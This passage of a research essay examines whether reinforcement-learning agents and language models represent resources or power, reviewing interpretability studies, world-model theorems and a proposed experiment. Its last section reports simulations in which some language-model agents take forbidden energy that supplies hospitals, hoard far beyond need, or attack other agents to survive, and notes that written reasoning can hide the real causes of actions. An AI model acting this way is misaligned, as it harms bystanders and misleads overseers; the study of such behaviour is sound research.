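| Direction of a box's next move from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent has information about its next box, but changing that information had little effect. Someone who had stopped after the first step would have missed this, and might have concluded that the agent picks its next box and then acts on that choice.

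A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, though. The researchers changed the activity only at the square where the box, target or agent was, so the rest of the network still contained the old plan. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a more precise method. They altered the states for the agent's own route and changed its action in 53 per cent of attempts. Those states affect the agent's moves only when it isn't pushing a box, which would partly explain the earlier failure.

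Good play doesn't establish what an agent represents, although in some tasks it is a strong hint. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) describes a task in which an agent sees a string of 0s and 1s, chooses about half of them itself, and earns a reward if the number of 1s ends up even. An agent that remembers whether the count so far is odd or even wins whenever it chooses the last symbol and half of the other games, or 75 per cent overall. Without that memory, it wins about half. Allchin trained agents on many such tasks and probed them for the hidden state, which in this task is whether the count is odd or even. High reward without the state was rare. More often, agents had neither the state nor high reward. In 103 of the tasks, including this one, no symbol ever erases the difference between two states, so an agent that loses track can't recover the state from later symbols.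 The probe failed to find the state in 86 of these tasks, usually when reward was also poor.

When reward depends on a running tally, a successful agent usually keeps one. But many collecting games display the agent's stock on the screen, so the agent doesn't need to remember what it holds.

### A network that collects keys

In the maze game Heist, an agent collects up to three keys, first blue, then green, then red, to open locks of the same colours and reach a gem. Researchers trained a small network on this game for about 800 million steps with PPO, the same model-free method that Langosco and colleagues used. They then trained probes to read which item the agent had to collect next. Accuracy was 20 per cent in the first layer, no better than guessing, and 99.3 per cent in the third. Probes for the direction of the agent's next move did better in later layers, reaching 67 per cent. The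 network seems to compute the target first and then how to get there.

The first five layers of this network consist of channels, each a rough map of the maze with a number for every place. Some channels in the first layer detected a particular item, but in the deeper layers, where the next target was easiest to read, the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem. The researchers put each item in turn at the end of the same path and had the agent make the same moves. A channel's overall level of activity depended on the item, but the activity rose and fell in almost the same pattern each time, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two layers they compared.

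These channels appear to mark places the agent still has to visit. Their activity was strongly negative around uncollected items and rose to nearly zero once the agent had picked them up. In a cross-shaped maze with one item in each arm, when the researchers set the activity to zero in three arms, the agent went into the fourth every time, although nothing blocked the others. The agent still avoided those three arms when the researchers moved the items around, so the intervention had removed the mark on a place, whichever item was there.

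Adding the same number to all the activity in a layer could also change which key the agent went for. The agent normally went for the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials. With 4.8 added, it went for the green key in 94 per cent. This may work because activity also rises when the agent has just collected the blue key and the green key is next. Steering it to the red key was less reliable. Such large shifts can also push a network into states that never occur in normal play.

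The cross-shaped maze had no locks, so the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key. This resembles the collection of surplus keys in the earlier experiment, and a learned value for keys, or just a learned order, would explain it. That puts the network at level 2 on the scale used here. Level 3 would require it to connect the blue key with what the blue lock keeps the agent from reaching, which none of these interventions tested.

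The shared channels are better described as marking the place to go next than as representing a category of resources. They also respond to the gem, which is the goal of the game and not a means to anything else.

These findings come from one game and one small network, and mostly from a single saved version of that network. Other versions also marked places, but the roles of particular channels changed. Earlier researchers found separate channels for the cheese in a simpler maze where cheese was the only thing to collect, so the arrangement may depend on how many different things an agent has to collect.

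### Why a full inventory can lower an agent's expectations

Crafter, the survival game in which agents trained to maximise empowerment gathered wood and made tools, has more kinds of item. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a PPO agent trained on the game's own rewards for 10 billion steps. By then it nearly always collected wood, stone, coal and iron, and in 35 per cent of games it collected a diamond, which is one of the two hardest achievements. The researchers changed one feature of the agent's observations at a time and recorded how its value function responded.

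A player can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 moments just before the agent mined its first diamond and made four versions of each, in which the agent had both the diamond and the pickaxe, only the diamond, only the pickaxe, or neither. They left out cases where the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe. The version with both had the highest predicted value in 95.6 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected from a random order. The same test with iron and the stone pickaxe gave 87.7 per cent.

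This ordering is weaker evidence than it looks, because the version with both items would also rank highest if the network had learned that a diamond adds 0.5 to the value and a pickaxe adds 0.2, with no connection between them. The best reason to doubt this explanation is that extra items in the inventory generally lower this agent's predictions. If a pickaxe always lowered them, the version with only the diamond would rank highest. A more direct test would check whether a diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't.

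Naderi and colleagues ran that kind of test for water. They set the agent's health and water level to low or high, and measured how much the predicted value rose when water was in view. In 82.3 per cent of 9,473 cases, the rise was greatest when the agent was both thirsty and weak. With cows and hunger, the figure was 83.2 per cent. The value of these resources to the agent therefore depends on its need, which is level 2.

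The researchers describe the value function as containing an implicit world model. The function does reflect some of the game's rules, but an agent can learn a value that depends on a combination of things without predicting what they do together. The corridor agent learned its estimate for the middle room entirely from past rewards, and that estimate was also higher with the key than without it.

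The most informative result for the question of power concerns the whole inventory. Naderi and colleagues took two observations from each of 10,000 games, one a fifth of the way through and the other four fifths of the way through, and swapped their inventories. In 89.1 per cent of the pairs, the predicted value for both observations was lower with the later inventory than with the earlier one.

The game's reward scheme explains this. Crafter rewards each of its 22 achievements only the first time the agent completes it in a game. This agent has no memory, so its inventory is its best record of what it has done. If it is holding a stone pickaxe, it must already have collected wood, placed a table, made a wooden pickaxe, collected stone and made the stone pickaxe, so at least five of the 22 rewards are no longer available.

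The pickaxe lets the agent mine iron, which it couldn't do before. Its power has increased, and its POWER would normally rise too, but its predicted value has fallen. The agent gathers well, and its value function uses the agent's stock mainly as a sign of progress.

The same pattern appears at the end of a game. In 69 per cent of games the agent walked into lava, which ends the game immediately without a penalty. Losing a point of health reduces the reward by 0.1, and because of discounting, regaining it ten steps later still leaves a net loss of about 0.01. Continuing to play can therefore lower the expected total reward of an agent with few achievements left. The predicted value was negative just before 72 per cent of these deaths, and in almost all cases food, water or energy was running out. Another agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, did not do this. An agent can therefore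 gather resources well and yet not stay alive, even though the usual lists of convergent means include both.

These experiments changed the agent's observations but did not locate any state inside the network. They tested only the value function, not the part that chooses moves. The network could still contain a state that tracks power but does not show up in the value function's output. The main results also come from a single training run.

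### Planning in agents trained without a model

The clearest evidence that model-free training can produce predictions comes from Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. Their agent had no built-in model of the game, but its network processed each observation several times before every move, and its layers preserved the layout of the board.

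The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. The probes did far better on the network's activity than on the raw board. When the answers were drawn as arrows, they formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when a promising route turned out to be blocked, the network often replaced it with a longer one. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

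Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these plans by building levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the network's last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns of similar strength. It made the agent push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.1 per cent for the random patterns.

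The 2025 follow-up by Taufeeque and colleagues explains part of the mechanism. Particular channels hold the plan, one or more for each direction, and high activity at a square means a box there will move that way. The connections between channels pass this activity to the square where the push would take the box, so they encode some of the game's movement rules. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases its last steps. Wiping the memory of 37 of these channels lowered the agent's success rate by 41 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 channels that Taufeeque and colleagues had identified as holding no long-term plan. They found similar channels in four other trained networks.

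The network may not compare whole plans as the model-based corridor agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a value attached to each competing plan and found none, though they had low confidence in that result.

The agent predicts what will happen to a box if it is pushed and uses that prediction, which is the kind of information that defines level 3. This isn't quite level 3 for a resource, because the agent never acquires a box and is instead rewarded for putting it in place. But the result removes one argument for placing model-free gatherers at level 2 by default, since their training method does not prevent them from learning what a key or a tool will do. Whether they learn it may depend on how much the game requires it and on the network's design. Short-sighted moves have severe consequences in Sokoban, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent would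 learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied a case closer to animal foraging. Their model-free agents had memory and lived in a world of 96 by 96 squares, but could see only 9 by 11 at a time. Food came in patches that ran out and slowly recovered, and predators appeared near them. The agents earned reward for keeping their health, food, water and energy above half. Each life began on a new map.

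The agents first explored in widening loops and later went more directly between patches they had already found. They tended to return to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and to avoid those where they had met more predators. Since most patches were out of sight, the network's memory must have held some information about them. This is good evidence for level 2, with values attached to particular places.

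The evidence for planning is less secure. A probe could read the agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past or future better than a simple baseline could. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues had also trained the agents to report their position relative to where they started. Without that extra training, the probe did no better than chance, so the reward alone had not produced this representation. The agents also did worse in large worlds without it. An agent's future position may also be readable because the network represents its current position and the agent has regular habits. The researchers did not alter the network's activity to see whether the agent would go somewhere else.

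In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that an agent moving towards food could be planning a route, deciding from moment to moment, or following a simple rule, and that its behaviour alone is hardly enough to tell which. They still regard the fact that future positions can be read from the agent's internal state as a strong sign of planning. Following the Sokoban experiments, researchers could test this by changing the state that seems to hold the next destination and seeing whether the agent changes course.

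### Has anyone looked for a general concept of resources?

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a program that learned chess by playing against itself, though it was given the rules and searched through possible moves. Among many other concepts, they tested whether its neural network represented material, which puts all the pieces on one scale and so resembles a total of a player's resources. They also tested for mobility, which compares how freely each side's pieces can move and so is closer to a measure of options.

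They then tried to predict the network's value estimates from these concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and mobility became important only relatively late. In the trained network, a probe could read the difference in piece count most easily from an early layer and much less easily from later ones. The network may use this information for other calculations and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

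McGrath and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. A probe for mobility might be detecting something else that accompanies mobility in real games, and they did not intervene on the network's activity. The concept of material also covers only chess pieces, which the network had processed millions of times, so finding it in the network doesn't show that the network would recognise a new kind of useful piece.

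Gold in the video game Dota 2 is a more typical resource, because players spend it on many different items. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks to predict future events from the memory of a model-free agent that had beaten the world champions. The networks predicted which buildings the agent's team would attack, typically 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They also predicted the agent's future gold and how its wealth would rank within its team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines that rank by "total resources collected", a single quantity that combines different kinds of holdings.

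However, Raiman and colleagues give accuracy figures for attacks on buildings, not for gold or wealth. The small networks were also more powerful than the usual simple probe, so they may have computed some of the information themselves rather than read it from the agent. The agent received reward for gaining gold, so it had reason to track gold even if it had no information about what gold could buy. Again, nobody changed the state to see what the agent would do.

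None of these studies tested whether agents have a category of useful holdings that extends to new kinds of object. A researcher could test this by training a probe on only keys and coins to detect useful holdings, then trying it on batteries. If the probe still worked, intervening on the representation it detects could show whether the agent uses that representation.

The lack of a positive result is therefore only weak evidence so far against a general concept of resources. Suppose you thought a certain agent was equally likely to have or lack this concept, and that the existing experiments had a 5 per cent chance of detecting it if present. Their failure to detect it should lower your estimate only from 50 per cent to about 49. In particular cases there are better reasons for doubt. If an agent has only ever needed keys for chests, a category that also includes batteries wouldn't help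 it, so training is unlikely to produce one.

In a game like Crafter, with a dozen kinds of item, a shared state would be more useful but also easy to misinterpret. Wood, stone and iron are all evidence that the agent has already earned some of its rewards, so a probe trained to find what they have in common might detect a measure of progress rather than a measure of power. Researchers could distinguish the two with a version of the bare-room test in which they enclose the agent in rock that its tools can't break. Only a measure of power should fall.

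## When does acquiring resources require a model of the world?

An agent that has opened thousands of chests can gather keys reliably with only a learned value for keys. It is harder to see how it could take up a crowbar, which has never earned it anything, unless it can predict what a crowbar does. This is probably the best argument that some resource-acquiring behaviour requires a world model. It has two premises and a conclusion:

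1. Reinforcement strengthens only behaviour that the agent has already tried and that has led to reward.
2. Open-ended acquisition means taking up new kinds of resource before they have led to any reward.
3. So an agent that acquires resources in an open-ended way must predict what a new thing will make possible.

Researchers call many things "world models", including video generators and policies that contain information about the world only implicitly (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Here the term keeps its earlier meaning, whether or not the agent uses the information to plan.

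### Similarity, curiosity and evolution

Taken literally, the first premise is false of neural networks. Training that makes an agent more likely to pick up a silver key usually makes it more likely to pick up a bronze one too, because the two keys produce similar activity in the network. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent even went after the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen. Language models generalise in a similar way. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) withheld some facts from training, of the kind "eagles have wings". The models inferred these facts fairly well when similar entities shared the property, but less well when the researchers chose questions that were hard to answer from similarity alone.

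Similarity can therefore lead an agent to new resources as long as things that look alike also work alike. But a crowbar can open a locked door, as a key can, and it looks more like a walking stick than like a key. The premise that acquiring new resources requires a model of the world therefore holds only for those that don't look like known things with the same use.

Curiosity is a problem for the argument's final step, because a curious agent picks up new things before they have brought any reward and without knowing what they do. Suppose it meets 20 new kinds of object, two of them useful. It tries all 20, the two useful ones bring rewards, and reinforcement makes the agent more likely to collect those two again. This works if the agent loses little by trying things and the reward comes soon. It works badly if the agent can carry only three objects, or if one object is a key whose lock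 is far away. The argument therefore holds only if open-ended acquisition means preferring the useful new things from the start.

An animal can inherit behaviour it has never tried. Eibl-Eibesfeldt's young squirrels went through the motions of burying the first nuts they were given, because their ancestors had already done the trial and error. But nuts were familiar to the species, and the stolen Christmas-tree ornaments suggest what happens when an inherited habit is applied to something the species has never met. Evolution could also produce a general tendency to explore or to watch what others use, though the animal would still have to learn what each new thing was good for.

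An agent that reliably prefers useful new things to useless ones that look just as inviting must still have some information about what they do, perhaps from having watched them in use. This weaker claim doesn't specify how much the agent must know or in what form. The planner in the Arbital article uses such information to acquire computing power, rather than repeating whatever has worked.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

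*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about a related kind of flexibility, the ability to pursue many different goals. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the left room, then picking up the key, then reaching the chest. It can also include alternatives, and achieving either one is enough. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

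The agent need not be perfect. For every goal ψ up to depth *n*, it must satisfy

$$P(\text{agent achieves }\psi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}\,P(\pi\text{ achieves }\psi)$$

The regret condition limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy, and δ is the largest shortfall allowed, as a fraction of that policy's success rate. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

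Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.7, this limit is 0.09 for an optimal agent with goals of depth 50, and 0.13 for an agent that succeeds half as often as the best policy. Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves the limit. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must carry information accurate to within about 0.06 if the condition holds for goals of depth 1,000.

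The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action has a particular effect once in 100 attempts, the error limit at depth 50 is 0.02, twice the effect's probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the condition without having learned that the effect ever happens.

### How the proof works

Suppose a worn key opens a lock with probability 0.7, and the lock snaps shut again after each attempt. The agent meets its goal if it first goes left and the key then works at most *r* times in ten tries, or if it first goes right and the key then works more than *r* times in ten. The agent can't influence how often the key works, so its best first move depends only on which result is more probable.

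| *r* | Probability of at most *r* successes | Probability of more than *r* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An observer who sees only an optimal agent's first moves will notice that they switch from right to left between 6 and 7. This switch happens only if the key works with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range.

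An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse alternative when *r* is 6 or 7, because that alternative is then still more than half as probable as the better one. It must choose correctly when *r* is 5 or 8, so its choices still reveal roughly how often the key works.

However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is short-sighted, meaning it is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next step, its policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities of different outcomes. For example, an agent that wants a chest open immediately, and can either use a key or kick the chest, needs to know only which is more likely to work. If kicking works 20 per cent of the time, the agent should use the key whether the key works 30 or 99 per cent of the time.

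The researchers also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, their agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not satisfy the regret condition. But its average performance was good, and the average error of the recovered probabilities still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

### Randomness, hidden states and narrower competence

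The original theorem assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random and can see the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. In the key example, an agent that picks its first move by tossing a coin succeeds half the time, whatever *r* is. It does at least half as well as the best policy while revealing nothing about the key. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half for agents that randomise.

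The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After the first move, an agent wandering at random will eventually make its ten attempts, and because the goals set no deadline, only the first move has to be right. The agent could even achieve the goal without receiving any sign that it had. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true probabilities. The extension therefore implies less about a forager whose rewards depend on what it can sense.

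*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent do well on every goal with the requirement that it do well on average across a set of test goals. The result also applies to agents that make random choices. When some of the state is hidden, the agent's memory must distinguish between past experiences that call for different predictions.

Requiring one failure rate for all goals is very demanding. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent that acts only on the current state can't maintain any failure rate below 1 as goals get deeper. They therefore test for knowledge of one transition at a time. An agent could have provably accurate information about keys but none about ropes.

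The range of an agent's goals matters greatly. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) show that if you initially know nothing about the transition probabilities of an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, an optimal policy for a single reward function reveals exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits about it. An environment with 20 states and five actions takes 1,900 independent probabilities to describe, but the policy reveals only about 46 bits about them. An agent that has only ever gathered keys for chests is much closer to the single-reward case than to the many-goal agent.

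### What the theorem implies about resources

An agent could satisfy the regret condition by habit. Suppose a trainer gave it the goals in the key example, with *r* running from 0 to 10, and rewarded it over thousands of games until it had learned the best first move for each. Anyone could use these 11 habits to estimate how often the key works. But no single state inside the agent need represent this probability, and the agent might be unable to use the estimate for anything else. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that an agent uses the model, whether for planning or for any other purpose.

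The theorem also concerns new goals, not the new means at issue in the argument from novelty. The theorem assumes that the set of states is fixed and that the agent is competent at goals involving those states, so it guarantees nothing about a crowbar that appears after training. It also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. This is often untrue when gathering resources, because a key may break permanently and an animal that runs out of food dies.

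An observer recovers a list of probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The list doesn't group keys with crowbars or mark the states from which the agent could achieve more. A theorist could combine it with a distribution over reward functions to calculate POWER, but the agent can achieve all its goals without that calculation. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that none of its goals depend on.

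A planner doesn't need these categories either. Suppose the model-based corridor agent sees a crowbar force open a chest. It adds this to its model, and its search finds that fetching the crowbar leads to the reward. The same search would find plans that use a hammer or a spare key, working out each case separately. The agent would be at level 3 for each object without reaching level 4. The plans inside Sokoban agents and DreamerV2's predictions of depleted patches also represent particular consequences, and neither requires a category of resources.

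### Would a general concept save computation?

Working out each case separately takes a lot of computation. If an agent has 40 possible actions and looks four steps ahead, it must consider 40⁴, or about 2.6 million, sequences. If it can tell that only five actions are worth considering at each step, it must consider only 625. An agent whose goals keep changing might therefore learn to group things by what they are useful for, simply because planning then takes less computation.

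*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for a version of this idea, using simulated robots that move blocks on a table. An affordance here is an action that is likely to have its intended result in the current situation, such as grasping a block when the hand is beside it. Planning that considered only affordances explored fewer branches and earned more reward than planning with a full model. But even with a perfect simulator, the planner failed badly when it was given the wrong affordances.

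However, an affordance such as "graspable" doesn't identify the things worth keeping, because a robot can grasp rubbish as easily as a key. A concept of resources would have to pick out things that help with many goals. It would save the most work when an agent has to choose what to carry before it knows what it will need. With 50 objects and 200 possible goals, checking every object against every goal takes 10,000 evaluations, whereas using a stored estimate of each object's general usefulness takes 50 look-ups. Once the agent knows its goal, checking the objects against it takes only 50 evaluations, and the general estimate may favour the wrong object.

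Another way to save computation is to store information that gives a value for each goal. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, review methods in which an agent trains without knowing its eventual reward function, then has to act well as soon as it receives one, with no further training or planning. One of the basic tools is the successor representation. For a given policy, it records how often the agent can expect to be in each future state *s*⁺, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these figures by the new rewards and adding up the results gives the value of the current state:

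$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s^{+}}M^{\pi}(s,s^{+})\,r(s^{+})$$

Suppose the figures with a key are 0.9 for the treasure room, 0.8 for the attic and 0.5 for the garden. Without the key they are 0, 0 and 0.5. If the only reward is 1 in the attic, the key is worth 0.8. If the only reward is in the garden, the key is worth nothing. The agent can collect the key exactly when it helps without storing any estimate of how useful keys are in general. (A full system would need such figures for many policies, so that it could choose a good one for each reward.)

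This is a good answer to the claim that an agent with varying goals must learn a concept of resources. The agent still needs a world model, though, because the stored figures are themselves predictions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about memory. If an agent's memory is good enough to estimate values for a sufficiently rich set of simple test goals, someone could use that memory to reconstruct approximately what each action will do next.

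The methods that Di Ventura and colleagues review also assume that only the rewards change. If new kinds of object keep appearing, the stored figures won't cover them. The case for a general concept is therefore strongest when goals and resources both keep changing, though even then an agent might work out each new object's uses separately.

### An experiment to separate the views

The nearest existing test is based on experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored any food and water they found, but went straight to the right place once they needed either. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze. The agents often passed the other five during training but never had to go to them. When tested, they were much worse at reaching those five than the trained objects. Supplying a memory of a relevant earlier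 episode helped, but they still did much worse than on the trained objects. An agent may therefore ignore a useful object because it can't retrieve what it has seen, so a fair test should show the new object's use shortly before offering it.

The environment in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) already has 2,111 suitable tools, including ramps, trampolines, fans and buckets, with a quarter reserved for the final test. Scripted interactions with a ball show what each tool does. *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (2025) describes a similar test in which the agent gets only a few observations of each unfamiliar tool and is not retrained. In both tests, the agent chooses which tool to use, so a new experiment would need to add the choice of whether to acquire a tool and keep it.

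Researchers could train agents in thousands of generated worlds where some objects open doors or bridge gaps and others do nothing. They would reshuffle the objects' appearances in each world, so that agents couldn't tell what an object does from how it looks. The agents would see demonstrations, pursue varied goals, and sometimes have to choose what to carry before they knew their goal.

Training of this kind would force the agents to remember something about their world. Yamin and colleagues prove that if two worlds require different actions in the same visible situation, a nearly optimal agent must have different memories in the two. Suppose the agent always reaches that situation, a wrong choice there reduces reward by 0.5 before discounting, discounting reduces rewards at that point to 80 per cent of their original value, and the agent's total reward is within 0.02 of the best possible.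 The distributions of its memories in the two worlds can then overlap by at most 10 per cent.

In the test, a machine would use an unfamiliar pump to drain an empty room, which earns the agent nothing. The researchers would then offer the agent that pump and an identical-looking one that did nothing when the machine tried it, and record which the agent took first. The two pumps would need different positions or labels so that the agent could tell them apart. Unlike a jay, a trained network can be restored to a saved state, so the researchers can repeat its first encounter with the pump as often as they like.

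Next, they would look for a state that distinguishes useful from useless holdings among familiar objects, replace it with its average value, and repeat the test. As a control, they would remove a random state of the same size.

| View of the agent | Its goal is behind water | Its goal is on dry land | It doesn't know its goal yet | After removal of the shared state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned values and similarity | No preference for the pump | No preference | No preference | No preference to lose |
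| Curiosity | Tries both | Tries both | Tries both | No preference to lose |
| Separate prediction for each goal | Takes the pump | Leaves both | Takes the pump if flooded rooms are likely | Preference remains |
| General concept of resources | Takes the pump | May take it as a reserve | Takes the pump | Loses the preference when the goal is unknown |

The last two views make similar predictions until the researchers remove the shared state. Even then, an agent with a general concept might take the pump when its goal is behind water, since it could work out that use separately. The agent's choice before it knows its goal is therefore the most informative.

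An agent could also pass the first part of the test by learning to take anything that had a visible effect in a demonstration. To check for this, the machine could demonstrate a switch that changes the colour of a lamp. An agent that followed this rule would take the switch as readily as the pump.

If removing the state had no effect, the network might hold the same information elsewhere. The researchers should therefore also add the state when the agent sees the useless double. If this made the agent take the double, and did the same with several other unfamiliar objects, it would be good evidence of a shared representation of useful things. The bare-room test would then check whether that representation also tracked the agent's power.

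## Do language models acquire resources because they have the concept of power?

The agents discussed so far had to learn about keys, apples or ramps from what they observed and the rewards they received. A language model first learns to predict human text, in which people save money, seize land and explain why. Before anyone gives it tools or a task, it can explain why a key, a bank loan and a spare battery are worth having. Developers then train many models further with reinforcement learning, for example on coding problems whose solutions can be checked by tests.

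By most behavioural criteria, a language model has a general concept of resources, and it can discuss power in both the broad and the social sense. This doesn't show that the concept makes it acquire things. A novelist needs a concept of power to write a convincing tyrant but doesn't have to want power. A language model could likewise use the concept only to predict what an ambitious character would do next, or it could acquire something by habit without using the concept.

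### Three routes to the same behaviour

Suppose an agent built on a language model runs a small web shop and rents a second server that nobody asked for. It may be imitating people, because growing businesses in its training text rent more servers. It may have reasoned that the shop would crash during next week's sale without the second server. Or reinforcement may have given it the habit, as with the scheduling program that kept requesting processors.

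These routes can combine, since a model learns from text how people reason about money, and reinforcement can then strengthen that kind of reasoning. But they lead to different predictions.

| Test | Imitation | Reasoning | Reinforced habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that the resource can no longer help | Continues if a person in such a story would | Stops | Continues until new rewards change it |
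| Change the agent's role but not its goal or the rules | Changes with the role | Little change | Little change if the situation still looks familiar |
| Compare the model before and after reinforcement | Already present before | May be present before | Appears or grows where acquiring has led to reward |
| Rewrite the agent's reasoning before it acts | May follow the new text | Follows the new text | Little change |

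The reasoning that many of these agents write before they act may not show why they act, though it would be easier to read. The model produces that text too, and it has learned from people, who often justify their actions with good reasons that weren't their real ones. In a 2023 experiment cited in *Representation Engineering* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with added hints towards random answers. The models' accuracy fell, but their written explanations generally didn't mention the hints.

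Written reasoning can also affect an agent's action while leaving out other causes of that action. The last test in the table shows whether the agent depends on what it wrote, but not why it wrote it. For example, an agent playing a greedy character may write the reasons such a character would give and then act on them.

### Agents that need energy to survive

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, placed four copies of the same language model in a simulated game lasting 13 turns. Each agent used one unit of energy per turn and was eliminated if it ran out. It could draw up to five units at a time from a shared battery, or ten from a power grid that, according to the prompt, supplied hospitals and homes. The prompt described using the grid as forbidden and a major ethical violation. It also set survival as the goal, so the study did not test whether agents come to value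 survival on their own.

When energy was scarce, all four agents could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two conditions, they started with enough to last the whole game. The researchers tested 11 models in 570 games. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B hardly ever used the grid, even when energy was scarce. Agents running Qwen 2.5 72B used the grid an average of 31.3 times per game when energy was scarce and 19.7 times when energy was most plentiful.

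The goal of surviving doesn't explain these numbers. At ten units each, 31.3 uses yield 313 units, about six times what four agents can consume in 13 turns. In the plentiful condition, the agents needed no extra energy. The surplus resembles the maze agent's extra keys, but the Qwen agents had never trained in this game, so reinforcement within it can't have produced the behaviour. They may have carried over a habit from other training, played the part of someone desperate, or reasoned badly about how much they needed.

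All 11 models could presumably have explained what energy was for, but some took far more than they could use and others left the grid alone. Having the concept therefore doesn't determine how much an agent takes.

Mohammadi and Yavari also gave some agents simulated emotions. After an agent used the grid, its next observation could include a sentence about feeling guilty, and after it cooperated, a sentence about feeling satisfied. Under scarcity, the simulated emotions reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid from 69 to 15 per cent of agents' turns. The energy was as useful as before, so an agent that cared only about survival had no reason to use the grid less. A model continuing the story of a remorseful character would use it less, but so would a model that gave more weight to the harm to people after being reminded of it.

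In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave their agents no goal. Their simulation follows Sugarscape, a classic model in which agents gather food on a grid. The prompt listed the possible actions and the energy each one used, but it also strongly hinted that the agents were in a story about survival, by warning "you die" if energy ran out and telling them they could kill others to get their energy.

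In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no other source of energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash each attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent. They suggest that its earlier attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. But the added sentence didn't change what energy did, so imitation could also explain the drop, as the model may simply have been continuing a different kind of story.

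The evidence for either reading is thin. The percentages represent five attacks in six trials and one attack in six. If the sentence had no effect, randomly dividing those 12 results into two groups of six would produce a drop this large about 4 per cent of the time, and the researchers compared eight models. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with and without the sentence.

A general drive to survive would also poorly explain the results of another of their tests, in which the agents were asked to fetch a treasure from beyond a poison zone that the prompt called deadly. Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead in every trial, although it attacked a neighbour for energy in half the trials of the other test. GPT-4o went ahead in only a third of trials.

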